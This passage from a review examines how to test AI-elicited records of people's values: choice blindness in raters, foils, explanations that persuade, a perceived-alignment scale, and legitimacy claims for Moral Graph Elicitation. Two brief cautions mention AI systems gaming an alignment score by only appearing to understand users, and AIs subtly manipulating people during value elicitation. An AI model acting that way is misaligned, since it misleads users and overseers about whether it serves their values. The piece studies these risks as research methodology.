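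### Profiles that fit everyone

People readily accept vague, general descriptions of themselves as accurate. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect or the Forer effect, after Bertram Forer, who reported it in 1949. *Would you be impressed*, a paper on applying magicians' techniques to chatbots, gives the example of telling someone that they have recently had to recover from a disappointment, which is true of most people. The paper also describes how the magician James Randi gave a class of students "personal" horoscopes. The students rated them as very accurate, then discovered that they had all received the same one.

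It is easy to describe a person's values in terms that almost anyone would accept. A chatbot could write "You care deeply about the people close to you, but you need the freedom to make your own decisions" without reading the person's interview. Words for values are also mostly flattering, and few people mind being told that they are loyal or curious.

People respond to AI predictions about their behaviour much as they respond to astrological ones. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), participants read fictitious predictions about themselves attributed to an AI system, astrology or a personality test, and generally found all three convincing. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that positive predictions made people see the AI's output as more valid, personal, reliable and useful. It also notes that people often rate a description more favourably when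 they think it was written for them, even if everyone received the same text. A prediction differs from a value profile, since someone can believe a forecast without recognising herself in it. But a developer who tells users that an AI has analysed months of their conversations invites the same response to a value profile.

One remedy is to write records that are specific enough to be wrong. "You care about fairness" is compatible with almost any view. "You would give a kidney to someone who has waited five years longer, even if another patient would gain five more years of life" rules out many views, and a participant who disagrees will probably notice. However, people sometimes accept even a specific statement that is the opposite of what they said.

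### Accepting a choice one didn't make

In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In 3 of 15 trials, a card trick left the participant holding the rejected face instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and that 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Psychologists call this failure to notice the swap choice blindness. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

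Most people care more about their moral views than their taste in faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with a moral survey. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements about current controversies in Sweden, such as whether the state should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. Some statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a new set of statements underneath. Someone who had just agreed that the state should not monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should.

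The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. Participants noticed a little under half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters, who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers, judged that 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

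People were more likely to notice a reversal if their opinion was extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice one than the rest. Politically active people noticed more reversals on current controversies than on general principles, perhaps because they had argued about those controversies before.

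Hall and colleagues are reluctant to treat every opinion that fails this test as unreal, because that would imply that half the Swedish population had no real view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. The procedure may also have discouraged objections. After participants read out a reversed statement, the experimenter summarised their supposed position ("so you do agree that…"), and contradicting a stranger takes some confidence. But the experimenters had stressed that they had no agenda and would not judge anyone's answers, and participants could easily say that they had misread the question.

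Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the ratings that developers use in RLHF. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After some of the choices, participants saw a new page with one reply, labeled as their selection, and were asked to justify choosing it. Four times per person, the reply shown was the one they had rejected. Participants raised no objection to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

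In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose a reply that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% probably overstates how often people would miss an error in a record of their own convictions. Most participants had presumably never wondered which of two explanations of Lucifer's nickname was better. They agreed with the dataset's original raters only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%, so many of their choices may have been close to arbitrary. Wu also counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that this wasn't the reply they had chosen. Criticising the reply on the screen didn't count. Two language models did the initial coding. When Wu asked about the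 experiment afterwards, nine people who had never objected described the manipulation.

The result means that a developer who asked raters to review and confirm their choices would catch few mistakes. The 91% figure is not an error rate for ordinary ratings, because nobody swaps replies in ordinary RLHF.

### When people notice and say nothing

The main challenge to this research is that people may see the swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs in 30 pairs. In eight of these trials, the researchers then used a computer to show them the rejected photograph and ask why they had chosen it. Participants spoke up in 56% of the eight trials. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick, showed them all the pairs and asked which had been swapped. Participants identified 84%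 of the swaps and wrongly picked about 3% of the other pairs.

Participants' pupils, which dilate when people are surprised, also widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when they said nothing. Ten participants never objected during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. Others who sometimes stayed silent assumed they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made an error.

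| Study | What people judged | Swaps nobody reported at the time | Swaps still undetected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson, Hall and colleagues | Faces | 87% | 70% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral principles | 66% | 56% |
| Hall and colleagues | Current moral controversies | 51% | 50% |
| Wu | AI replies | 91% | Not measured for each swap |
| Grassi and colleagues | Photographs | 44% | 7% |

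The last column isn't strictly comparable because the researchers asked in different ways. Grassi and colleagues told people about the trick before asking them to identify the swaps, so some may have worked out the answer by comparing the picture they remembered explaining with the one they preferred. The researchers also swapped 8 of 30 choices, and people spoke up more often as the experiment went on. Only 10 of the 41 objected to the first swap, although 31 identified it later. Still, the pupil measurements are hard to explain if people noticed nothing.

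Under either explanation, someone testing an elicitation method can't treat silence as endorsement. A person who reads through her value profile without complaint may agree with it, but she may also have missed the errors, assumed that she clicked the wrong button, or decided that the researchers knew what they were doing. People who miss errors need to read more carefully, while people who notice them but keep quiet need to know that objections are welcome.

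Showing someone a wrong record can also change what she wants. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people can come to like a rejected option more within seconds of being told they chose it. Wu cites a study in which swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices, and another in which reversed political answers shifted people's voting intentions. A false profile could therefore become more accurate because its subject has accepted it, so a tester should finish any retest or prediction test before showing participants their results.

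### Comparing the record with foils

A foil is a false or random result that the tester shows alongside the real one. If people accept the foil as often as the real result, their acceptance is not evidence that the real result is right. *AI and My Values* used foils in a study of 20 people in their twenties, recruited through the researchers' personal and professional contacts. Each participant chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that behaved like a friend and never asked about values directly. They sent it 159 messages on average and also filled in the 57-item values questionnaire.

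In an interview, each participant then read AI-written answers to five questions. Two were the same for everyone, such as whether a thriving society depends more on community bonds or on individual freedom. Participants had written the other three themselves, as questions they would ask a potential friend. For each question there were four unlabelled answers, from personas built on the participant's chats, on their questionnaire scores, on random values, and on the opposite of their values. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and the researchers rescaled the averages:

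rescaled rating = (average rating − 1) / 5 × 100%

| What the AI's answers were based on | Rescaled rating | Difference from random values |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 77% | +26 points |
| The participant's questionnaire | 73% | +22 points |
| Random values | 51% | 0 |
| The opposite of the participant's values | 35% | −16 points |

The 26-point gap between 77% and the 51% scored by answers based on random values is more informative than the 77% alone, which might suggest that the AI got about three-quarters of a person's values right. The random-value answers scored as high as they did partly because they were agreeable and general. Participants remarked that such an answer was "nice" or could fit any kind of value, which is the Forer effect. The 4-point difference between the chats and the questionnaire is too small to mean much with 20 participants.

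The same study shows how a rating can mislead when participants have no alternative to compare against. Participants also explored a map of the topics that the AI had extracted from their chats, and 18 of the 20 agreed that it accurately represented their values. But nobody saw a map with the same topics and different conclusions about what mattered, so the participants may have been confirming only that they had talked about those topics.

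Random values are a fairly easy comparison to beat. They may put wealth above friendship or obedience above honesty, which few people do, so an AI that gave everyone the same popular values could score well without knowing anything about the individual. The study offers some evidence of this. The AI also answered the questionnaire on each participant's behalf, and for the value of thinking independently, 75% of its answers were within one point of the participant's own. Yet its weighted kappa for that value, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.01, so its answers showed almost nothing about which participants cared more about independent thought than others.

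The average participant's values would be a better comparison than opposite values, for the same reason that Park and colleagues' simulations had to beat the most common answer as well as random guessing. Another participant's real record is better still, because it is as specific and coherent as the person's own. Showing people opposite values mainly tests whether they are paying attention, and even then their ratings can be hard to interpret. One participant gave a 6 to both an answer based on his chats and its supposed opposite, explaining that they didn't contradict each other.

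Foils also need to match the real record in everything except the values. The answers based on chats could imitate how a participant writes and mention details of her life, such as a fear of heights, which the other answers couldn't. Participants commented on style more than anything else, and the researchers acknowledge that their "like me" rating combines how an answer sounds with the position it takes. Some of the 26 points may therefore come from imitating the participant's writing style. To remove this advantage, a tester could have the AI write every answer in the participant's style, with the same personal details, and change only the values behind it. Participants could also rate separately whether they agree with an answer and whether it sounds like them.

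The study's other comparison removed most of these cues. Participants saw two charts of their scores on 19 values, one from their questionnaire and one from the AI's reading of their chats, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) thought the questionnaire chart represented them better. If people had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. So the chats did at least as well as the questionnaire when participants read prose in a familiar voice, but clearly worse when they looked at charts. However, some participants may have recognised their own questionnaire answers in the chart.

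Some of the five who preferred the AI's chart had good reasons. One realised that she had misread several of the questions. Another thought that, as a Korean, she had kept to the middle of the scale, and that the AI's more extreme scores suited her better. A third found the AI most convincing on the questions he had considered most ambiguous. In such cases, asking people which result they endorse can correct errors in their own answers.

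### Explanations that persuade

Participants in *AI and My Values* could also read the AI's explanation for each of its answers, which often made errors easy to spot. The AI inferred that one man cared little about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, and he found the link absurd. It inferred that a woman cared intensely about never being shamed because she had joked about being "embarrassed to exist". She had rated that item 3 out of 6 herself and stood by her rating, since she didn't much mind what other people thought of her.

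But explanations can also lead people to give up their own views. One participant had rated the importance of living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats, mistaking his silence for indifference. It explained that he didn't really think about this, and the fluent wording made the mistake so convincing that he agreed. The researchers describe this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment.

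It is also possible that the AI was right and that he had overrated the value on the questionnaire. The interview can't settle this, because he gave his second opinion immediately after reading the argument for it. A tester could have learned more by recording his verdict before showing him the explanation, and by giving some participants an equally fluent explanation for a wrong score. If people switch to the wrong score as often as to the AI's real one, the explanations are persuading them whether or not the score is right. The researchers recommend that explanations include the case against a conclusion, the AI's uncertainty and the messages it relied on.

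### A scale for perceived alignment

People may endorse a written record of their values and still dislike how an AI system acts on it. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon et al., 2026) introduces a questionnaire about the system's behaviour, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, which measures how closely users think a system's values, goals and preferences match their own. Earlier studies had mostly used their own questions, so nobody could compare their results.

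The researchers collected 1,429 items from existing questionnaires and removed duplicates and irrelevant items, leaving 274. They cut these to 106 using seven experts' ratings of relevance. About 600 people then watched or read one of six scenarios, such as a robot that enforces a patient's health goals against the patient's will, and rated the system on all 106 items. Using statistical analysis, the researchers found two groups of items that people tended to answer in similar ways. After a check with about 260 new people, 13 items remained.

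Eight items measure "value understanding", for instance whether the system knows why the user prefers a certain action. Five measure "value manifestation", or whether the system's actions and results reflect what the user wanted. One of these is "[This system/agent] led me away from what I wanted." Users answer on a five-point scale. The tester reverses the answers to the five manifestation items, averages each group of items, and then averages the two scores. A six-item version also exists.

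Hegemann and colleagues validated the scale in much the way that Cronbach and Meehl recommended:

- Answers within each group of items were consistent with one another (0.89 for understanding and 0.91 for manifestation, where 1 is perfect).
- Scores rose with trust in the system (correlations of 0.60 and 0.64) and fell with how creepy people found it (−0.45 and −0.54).
- Scores were almost unrelated to a general liking for technology (0.11 and 0.17).
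- People gave higher scores to a self-driving car that turned carefully than to one that took a risk, and to a travel assistant that planned a trip to London in England than to one that chose London, Ontario, and ignored the user's budget.

The last of these results is the most direct evidence, but it leaves some doubt about what the scale measures. Booking the wrong London looks more like incompetence than a difference in values, and manifestation scores correlated most strongly with trust in the system's reliability and competence (0.67). The two groups of items may also differ because all the understanding items are favourable to the system and all the manifestation items are critical of it. People who tend to agree with whatever they read would make the two groups look more distinct than they are. But the bad turn and the wrong city lowered manifestation scores much more than understanding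 scores, which suggests that the distinction is at least partly real.

The researchers ran no retest because, they argued, perceived alignment depends on the interaction and isn't a stable characteristic of the person. This is reasonable for someone who uses a system every day, whose opinion should change if the system does something foolish. But the participants in these studies watched recordings or read fixed texts. Hegemann and colleagues could have shown some of them the same recording a week later, so that any change in their scores could not have come from the system's behaviour. Without such a retest, if a system's score rises from 3.4 to 3.7 after an update, the developer can't tell how much one user's score would have changed anyway. Averaging over many users reduces this problem, but it doesn't help when evaluating a system personalised to one user.

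The scale has no established norms, so a score of 3.7 means little except in comparison with another score. A developer could compare scores to test a value record indirectly. An assistant could follow a participant's own record for some tasks and a stranger's for others, without telling her which, and she could fill in the scale after each task. If the scores hardly differ, either the record contains little about her or the assistant isn't using it.

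Hegemann and colleagues also suggest that developers might train AI systems to raise their scores on the scale, but they warn that such a system may learn only to appear to understand users. They recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression. The warning applies to any endorsement test, because a developer who selects the profiles people accept most readily will end up with flattering ones.

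### Running an endorsement test

Suppose a tester has interviewed 40 people about kidney allocation and written a one-page record for each. Each participant should see two records, their own and another participant's, in random order and in the same style. The tester shouldn't reveal which is which, or whether a person or an AI wrote them. If the records contained no information about individuals, about 20 participants would pick their own, and 27 or more would do so only about one time in 50. Adding a third record that describes what most participants think would show whether people prefer their own to that.

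Participants also need a way to reject both options. One person in *AI and My Values* felt torn because the loyalty and reliability he valued appeared in only one of the two charts. Someone in this position should be able to answer "neither" or "partly", and to edit the text. The instructions should say that some statements may be wrong and that finding them is part of the task, so that nobody assumes an error is deliberate. When a participant rejects a statement, the tester should ask whether it is false, badly worded, or, as with the customer and the crisps, true of her behaviour but not something she values.

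A tester can check how carefully people read by planting errors. Suppose a record has 40 statements and the tester reverses five of them. If participants correct three of the five on average, they are catching about 60% of the planted errors. If they also reject six of the other 35 statements, those 35 probably contain about ten errors (6 / 0.6), including four that participants missed. The real number could be higher, because ordinary errors are usually subtler than reversals, or lower, if people reject some accurate statements. Afterwards the tester has to point out every planted error, because people can adopt opinions they are told are theirs.

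The tester should ask again some weeks later, showing participants the original record, their edited version and a foil, all unlabelled, before they read any explanations. Someone who still prefers her edited version probably meant the changes. If she now prefers the original, she may have edited it on a whim, or an explanation may have persuaded her only briefly. The participant who gave up his view on national security could rate that item again without seeing the AI's argument.

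## Asking participants whether the process was legitimate

A participant can accept everything in her own record and still object to what a developer does with it. Suppose a hospital combines the records of 500 people into one policy for allocating kidneys. One participant's record gives most weight to waiting time, and she agrees that it describes her, but the policy prioritizes years of life. A tester needs a legitimacy rating to learn what she thinks of the policy and of how the hospital arrived at it, because asking her again whether the record describes her won't reveal either.

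### Perceived and deserved legitimacy

A survey can only measure perceived legitimacy, which is how far people accept an authority or a process. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from normative legitimacy, which depends on whether the process meets a standard that would justify accepting it. If the hospital consulted only healthy volunteers and all 500 called the process fair, patients on the waiting list would still have good reason to reject a policy they had no say in. A careful process can also be unpopular just because many people dislike the result.

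People may object to different parts of a process. Input legitimacy concerns whether the organisers consulted the right people and counted their contributions properly. Procedural legitimacy concerns how the organisers ran the process, such as whether they treated everyone with respect and decided impartially. Output legitimacy concerns the result, including whether it is a reasonable compromise and whether outsiders can check it. A single question about whether "the process was fair" combines all three.

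### How Moral Graph Elicitation works

Klingefjord and colleagues designed Moral Graph Elicitation to combine many people's values into one guide for training a language model, and they made legitimacy one of its six aims. They tested it on 500 Americans recruited online to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third is about what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes.

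GPT-4 first interviews the participant about what ChatGPT should consider when it answers the question. Many people begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asks what good the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it or whom she admires for doing so, and what she or that person paid attention to at the time. It leaves out anything that matters only as a means to something else and puts the rest on a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can ask for changes before she submits the card. In the trial, the interview produced a card for 97% of participants.

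A language model then merges cards that would direct a person's attention to the same things, so that one card can stand for several people. When the researchers checked afterwards, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well.

Next, GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who used to follow one card and now follow another. In one story, a parent who used to focus on discipline realises that sparking the child's curiosity covers everything that mattered about discipline. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser, rather than which value the participant prefers. Klingefjord and colleagues use "wiser" to mean that the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with another concern.

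If enough participants agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one and label it with a context, such as advising someone in distress. The values and arrows form the moral graph. The first report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), explains that the researchers discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Since 500 people reading three stories each could cast at most 1,500 votes, each arrow received at most about 15 votes on average.

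The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, to find the winning values. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly. If some participants consider A wiser than B, and others consider D wiser than A, D gets some credit from both groups. This can raise the score of a value that few people hold at first. Women who had considered an abortion most often expressed a value called "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of their 60 conversations. It rose in the PageRank order as the researchers added more participants' votes, but fell slightly when they counted only direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts beforehand, although it is a single example.

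### A participant who kept objecting

A published transcript shows how much can depend on the interview. One participant first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion is murder. The chatbot asked her several questions about her own life, then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She approved it for Christians but objected that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their faith would violate her own.

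The chatbot replied that the card would not guide ChatGPT's interactions with all users. She objected again, and it asked her to consider only her own interactions with ChatGPT. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The transcript shows no change to the card.

This reassurance was misleading. The Meaning Alignment Institute wanted to use the graph to train one model for people of every background, so her card could have contributed to the behaviour she objected to. If she later called the process fair, her rating would partly reflect the false description she was given.

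Klingefjord and colleagues consider this interview a success because it moved from an ideological statement to something more personal. Under the winning value in her part of the graph, ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. A critic could reply that the belief she expressed most firmly has disappeared. The method treats "abortion is murder" as a slogan with a value behind it, but she may have meant it as a moral claim about what the girl should do. If the interviews leave out such claims and the researchers discard disputed arrows, some of the agreement in the final graph comes from the method's design.

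### What participants agreed to

After the trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. They were endorsing their own recorded values more than rating the process's legitimacy, since the survey asked whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Participants whose first message was more ideological answered no differently, but nearly everyone agreed, so there was little variation for any factor to explain.

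The main evidence of legitimacy is another figure, 89%. Its stated meaning varies within the paper and differs again in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that shares several authors with the first.

| Passage | What 89% of participants agreed to |
|---|---|
| Main text of Klingefjord and colleagues | Their value ended up in a fair position in the graph |
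| Abstract of the same paper | The final graph was fair, even if their value wasn't voted the wisest |
| Appendix of the same paper | They endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, less wise one |
| Edelman and colleagues | Both the process and the output were fair |

These claims differ because a participant could think that the votes put her value in a fair position and still consider it better than the winner. The appendix restricts the figure to people whose value lost, while the main text applies it to everyone. The main text describes the question in the most detail, so its account is probably the most reliable. According to that account, participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. So they were judging a middle position among three cards, not assessing all 85 values, and a middle position is easier to accept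 than last place.

The study also had no comparison group, such as participants shown the same three cards with the arrows reversed. If 85% of them had called that order fair too, the 89% would mostly reflect politeness or indifference.

The researchers compared their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, with Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They ran two Polis consultations with 300 Americans each. One repeated the exercise behind Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project to draft a chatbot's principles with public input, and the other used the abortion question. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every survey question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy.

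This comparison is more informative than the 89% alone, but it doesn't show which part of the method made the difference. One group had a personal conversation about what mattered to them, while the other mostly read and voted on short statements. For the abortion question, the researchers started the Polis consultation with 25 opening messages from the chatbot interviews, so Polis users were voting on the kind of raw opinion that the interviews were meant to refine. People may have liked being interviewed, whatever they thought of the graph. Giving both groups the same interview and then combining their values in different ways would separate the effect of the interview from that of the graph.

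### Stories that persuade

A more basic problem with the votes on wisdom is that participants saw only the argument for each change of values, because Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph and that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway people.

Other experiments give reason for concern. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT's advice influenced people's judgments about whether to sacrifice one life to save five, even when it came without an argument. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations changed people's ratings of how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Participants rated the acts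 again about two weeks later to test whether the changes lasted. Reading a story about a fictional parent differs from receiving advice, so the effect could be smaller. But a reader's vote that someone became wiser doesn't prove that the reader found the reasoning sound.

A tester could have GPT-4 write a story for each direction. In one, a parent moves from discipline to curiosity. In the other, a parent who always followed the child's curiosity learns that children also need discipline to pursue what interests them. Each participant would read only one story. If most readers of each story think the parent became wiser, the votes reflect the storytelling more than the values. The arrow is more credible if the second story is just as well written but doesn't convince people.

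Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether participants considered the cards useful beyond the question that produced them. Participants saw six cards, some from their own question and some from the other two, and selected those that would be wise to apply to their own question. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of those from the others. The researchers didn't check whether the cards predicted any later choice, or ask participants to vote again after a few weeks.

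The researchers interpret this as evidence that the cards generalise. Helping someone find an experienced mentor, for example, could be good advice for both a worried parent and a pregnant girl. But the percentages would also match if people couldn't tell which cards were relevant and picked whatever sounded wise. Participants rejected more than 60% of the cards, but they may have been choosing by tone or by similarity to their own views. The software also selected the six cards for their similarity to the participant's own value, which would tend to make cards from different questions look alike.

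The result also fits poorly with Klingefjord and colleagues' claim that values depend heavily on context, which is why every arrow has a label. If that claim is right, a question about rioters' weapons should call for somewhat different values from a question about homework. It would help to add a few cards from a remote subject, such as how to edit a poem. If participants chose those 38% of the time too, they were probably not judging relevance.

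### The people and consequences left out

Klingefjord and colleagues say they didn't ask whether participants thought the right group had been consulted, so they have no direct measure of that part of input legitimacy. They also didn't ask people outside the group, though the resulting model would affect them too, including ChatGPT users in Nigeria or Brazil and a ten-year-old whose parent asks it for advice. Asking only participants also tends to inflate the ratings, because people who distrust AI or dislike the project are less likely to sign up.

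Participants judged the graph before it had any consequences. The Meaning Alignment Institute warned in 2023 that satisfaction would probably fall once a model's behaviour depended on the graph and some people disliked the results. It planned a larger graph with 100 questions and participants from around the world, followed by a test of whether users preferred a model trained on it. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord described a project to train an open model and have crowd workers evaluate it, but the final report there contains no results. As of February 2026, the institute's newsletter listed no post announcing a larger graph or a user test.

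Edelman and colleagues report no new test of the method either. They leave open whether it can work for larger and more diverse populations, and whether values elicited this way can guide AI systems as users would want. They also warn that when people develop a description of their values in a long conversation with an AI, their satisfaction may mean that the AI understood them or that it subtly manipulated them. Their warning is about methods that record values as unstructured text, but Moral Graph Elicitation also relies on a chatbot's questions and a model's stories, so the same doubt applies to its 89%.

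### Measuring acceptance among people who lose

Ratings from people who got what they wanted are weak evidence of legitimacy, because they may simply like the outcome. Pan and colleagues measured how much this matters for decisions about social media posts. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each, to remove a controversial post or leave it up. The researchers chose the decisions at random and attributed each one to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. After each decision, participants rated five statements from 1 to 5:

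- They were satisfied with how the process handled the decision.
- The process can be trusted.
- The process can be fair and impartial.
- Facebook should keep using the process.
- The process should be the authority that makes such decisions.

The researchers added each person's answers to the five statements for a score between 5 and 25. The answers were highly consistent (0.92, where 1 is perfect). This makes the total reliable, but it may also mean that people formed one general impression and repeated it five times.

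Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Agreement with the decision had a much larger effect, raising the score by about 7.4 points from the strongest disagreement to the strongest agreement. The first statement, about satisfaction, inflates this effect somewhat because being satisfied is almost the same as liking the outcome, but the researchers found similar patterns when they analysed each statement separately.

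The effect of the process may have been small because participants learned so little about it. They read only a brief description of who had decided and, if the decision was to remove the post, the category of violation, such as hate speech. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) gave participants much more information. Its 181 participants voted on three proposals, such as raising the American minimum wage to $30 an hour, and then learned that each decision had gone against them. Political scientists call accepting such a decision losers' consent. Before learning the outcome, about half of the participants explored a map of other people's predicted positions and listened to recordings of them describing their work and lives. Some participants had also given a 45-minute interview to an AI a week earlier.

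Among those who hadn't been interviewed, the map raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was reached by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, but the evidence for this was weaker. Participants' support for the policies hardly changed, so they seem to have trusted the decisions more without coming to agree with them. In follow-up interviews with 22 people, Fulay and colleagues found that willingness to accept a decision depended less on agreeing with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. One person complained that "the majority supported it" was not a reason. Another admitted to feeling heard only when the vote went the way they wanted.

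This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues, because everyone in the newer experiment lost, so it can't show how much more they would have trusted a decision they liked. It suggests that seeing reasons can make a loss easier to accept. The benefit was much smaller for people who had given an interview, whose trust rose by about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and resented losing more. Among people who never saw the map, the interview made them feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations. That supports the suspicion that interviews alone could account for some of Moral Graph Elicitation's advantage over Polis, though people who return for a second session a week later may differ from new recruits.

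The experiment also shows how far perceived legitimacy can depart from deserved legitimacy, because it increased trust in votes that had never taken place. The recordings were real, but the researchers selected which people appeared on the map so that the crowd's predicted support matched the outcome they had planned. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. One participant suspected that the percentages were fake, but hearing their own voice among the recordings reassured them. The design was reasonable for an experiment and let the researchers study losing under controlled conditions.

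A tester should therefore report the ratings of people who lost separately. Suppose 300 of 500 participants get the outcome they wanted and all call the process fair. If 55 of the other 200 call it unfair, the overall approval rate is still 89%, even though more than a quarter of those who lost objected. The tester should also survey people whom the system affects but nobody consulted, and give everyone an accurate account of how the organisers used the answers. A second survey after people have used the system would show whether they still accept the process once they have experienced its results.

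### When acceptance is part of the goal

When a record serves one person, these weaknesses make legitimacy ratings little more than a poor substitute for checking whether the record is accurate. A shared system is different because no policy can match everyone's values. If some people want kidneys to go to whoever has waited longest and others want to save the most years of life, some of them will have to live under a policy they consider mistaken, even if the hospital has perfect records of their values.

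Part of the hospital's aim is to reach a decision that people can accept even if they disagree with it. Pan and colleagues cite the political scientist James Gibson, who studies the goodwill that lets people tolerate decisions they oppose. Their example is the US Supreme Court's ruling on the disputed presidential election of 2000. People complied quickly, and the court's standing suffered no measurable damage. A hospital or an AI developer without such goodwill may face a new fight over every unpopular decision. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly argue that, with AI, a good answer isn't enough if the people who live with it have no reason to endorse how the developers reached it.

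This defence supports measuring acceptance, but only when people know what they are accepting. The participant with the "Religious Adherence" card could give a meaningful rating if the researchers told her that it might shape ChatGPT's answers to Muslims and Buddhists and showed her the value that had beaten hers before asking whether she still thought the process was fair.

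## What to do when the criteria disagree

An elicitation method rarely does equally well on all five criteria, and averaging its scores can hide what needs repair. A method with 95 for stability and 45 for endorsement has the same average as one with 70 for both, but it needs a different repair. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that inconsistent RLHF ratings need different remedies depending on their cause, in reply to researchers who would handle them with a richer statistical model of noise. In their view, a developer should discard or discount answers from people who have no opinion, improve the questions when people form opinions while answering, and repair the task when people misunderstand it.

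### Thinking can make answers less stable

*The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) found that people answered less consistently after careful thought. In one experiment, 32 students rated how attractive they found some Chinese characters, then rated them again about 50 minutes later. The researchers told half of them to think hard and look for clear reasons, and the other half to go with their first impression. On a scale 50 points wide, ratings changed by an average of 7.9 points among those who deliberated and 5.8 points among the others.

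Another experiment with jelly beans included students who received neither instruction. Their ratings changed by 3.4 points, about as much as those of students who followed their first impression (3.2) and less than those of students who deliberated (4.7). This suggests that deliberating reduced consistency, rather than first impressions increasing it. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis think that deliberation draws attention to whatever is easy to put into words, which may differ from one occasion to the next.

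These experiments were small, and the result for the Chinese characters was barely statistically significant. The deliberation was also brief, at under five seconds per character compared with about two and a half for first impressions, so the results may not apply to an hour's interview about kidneys. But Keswani and colleagues also found that participants who took longer over the repeated pairs were modestly less stable, after allowing for how difficult each pair was for them.

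Lower stability doesn't necessarily mean a worse record, because people who rely on a shortcut can give very stable answers. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis give the example of someone who judges apartments only by the number of electrical sockets in the kitchen. An interview that made her think about rent and daylight could make her answers less stable and still produce a better account of what she wants in a home.

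Asking for reasons can also shift people's answers in a particular direction. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that people who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral norms in dilemmas, although they took no longer to answer than the comparison group.

A tester could find out whether the change lasts by asking for a participant's judgments before the interview, just after it and two weeks later. If she changes her mind during the interview and keeps the new view, a tester who compared only her first and last answers would mistake this for instability. If she changes her mind again in the following two weeks, the interview probably hasn't helped her settle anything. A second group should answer on the same three occasions without an interview, because some people would have changed their answers anyway.

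### Endorsed values that don't show in behaviour

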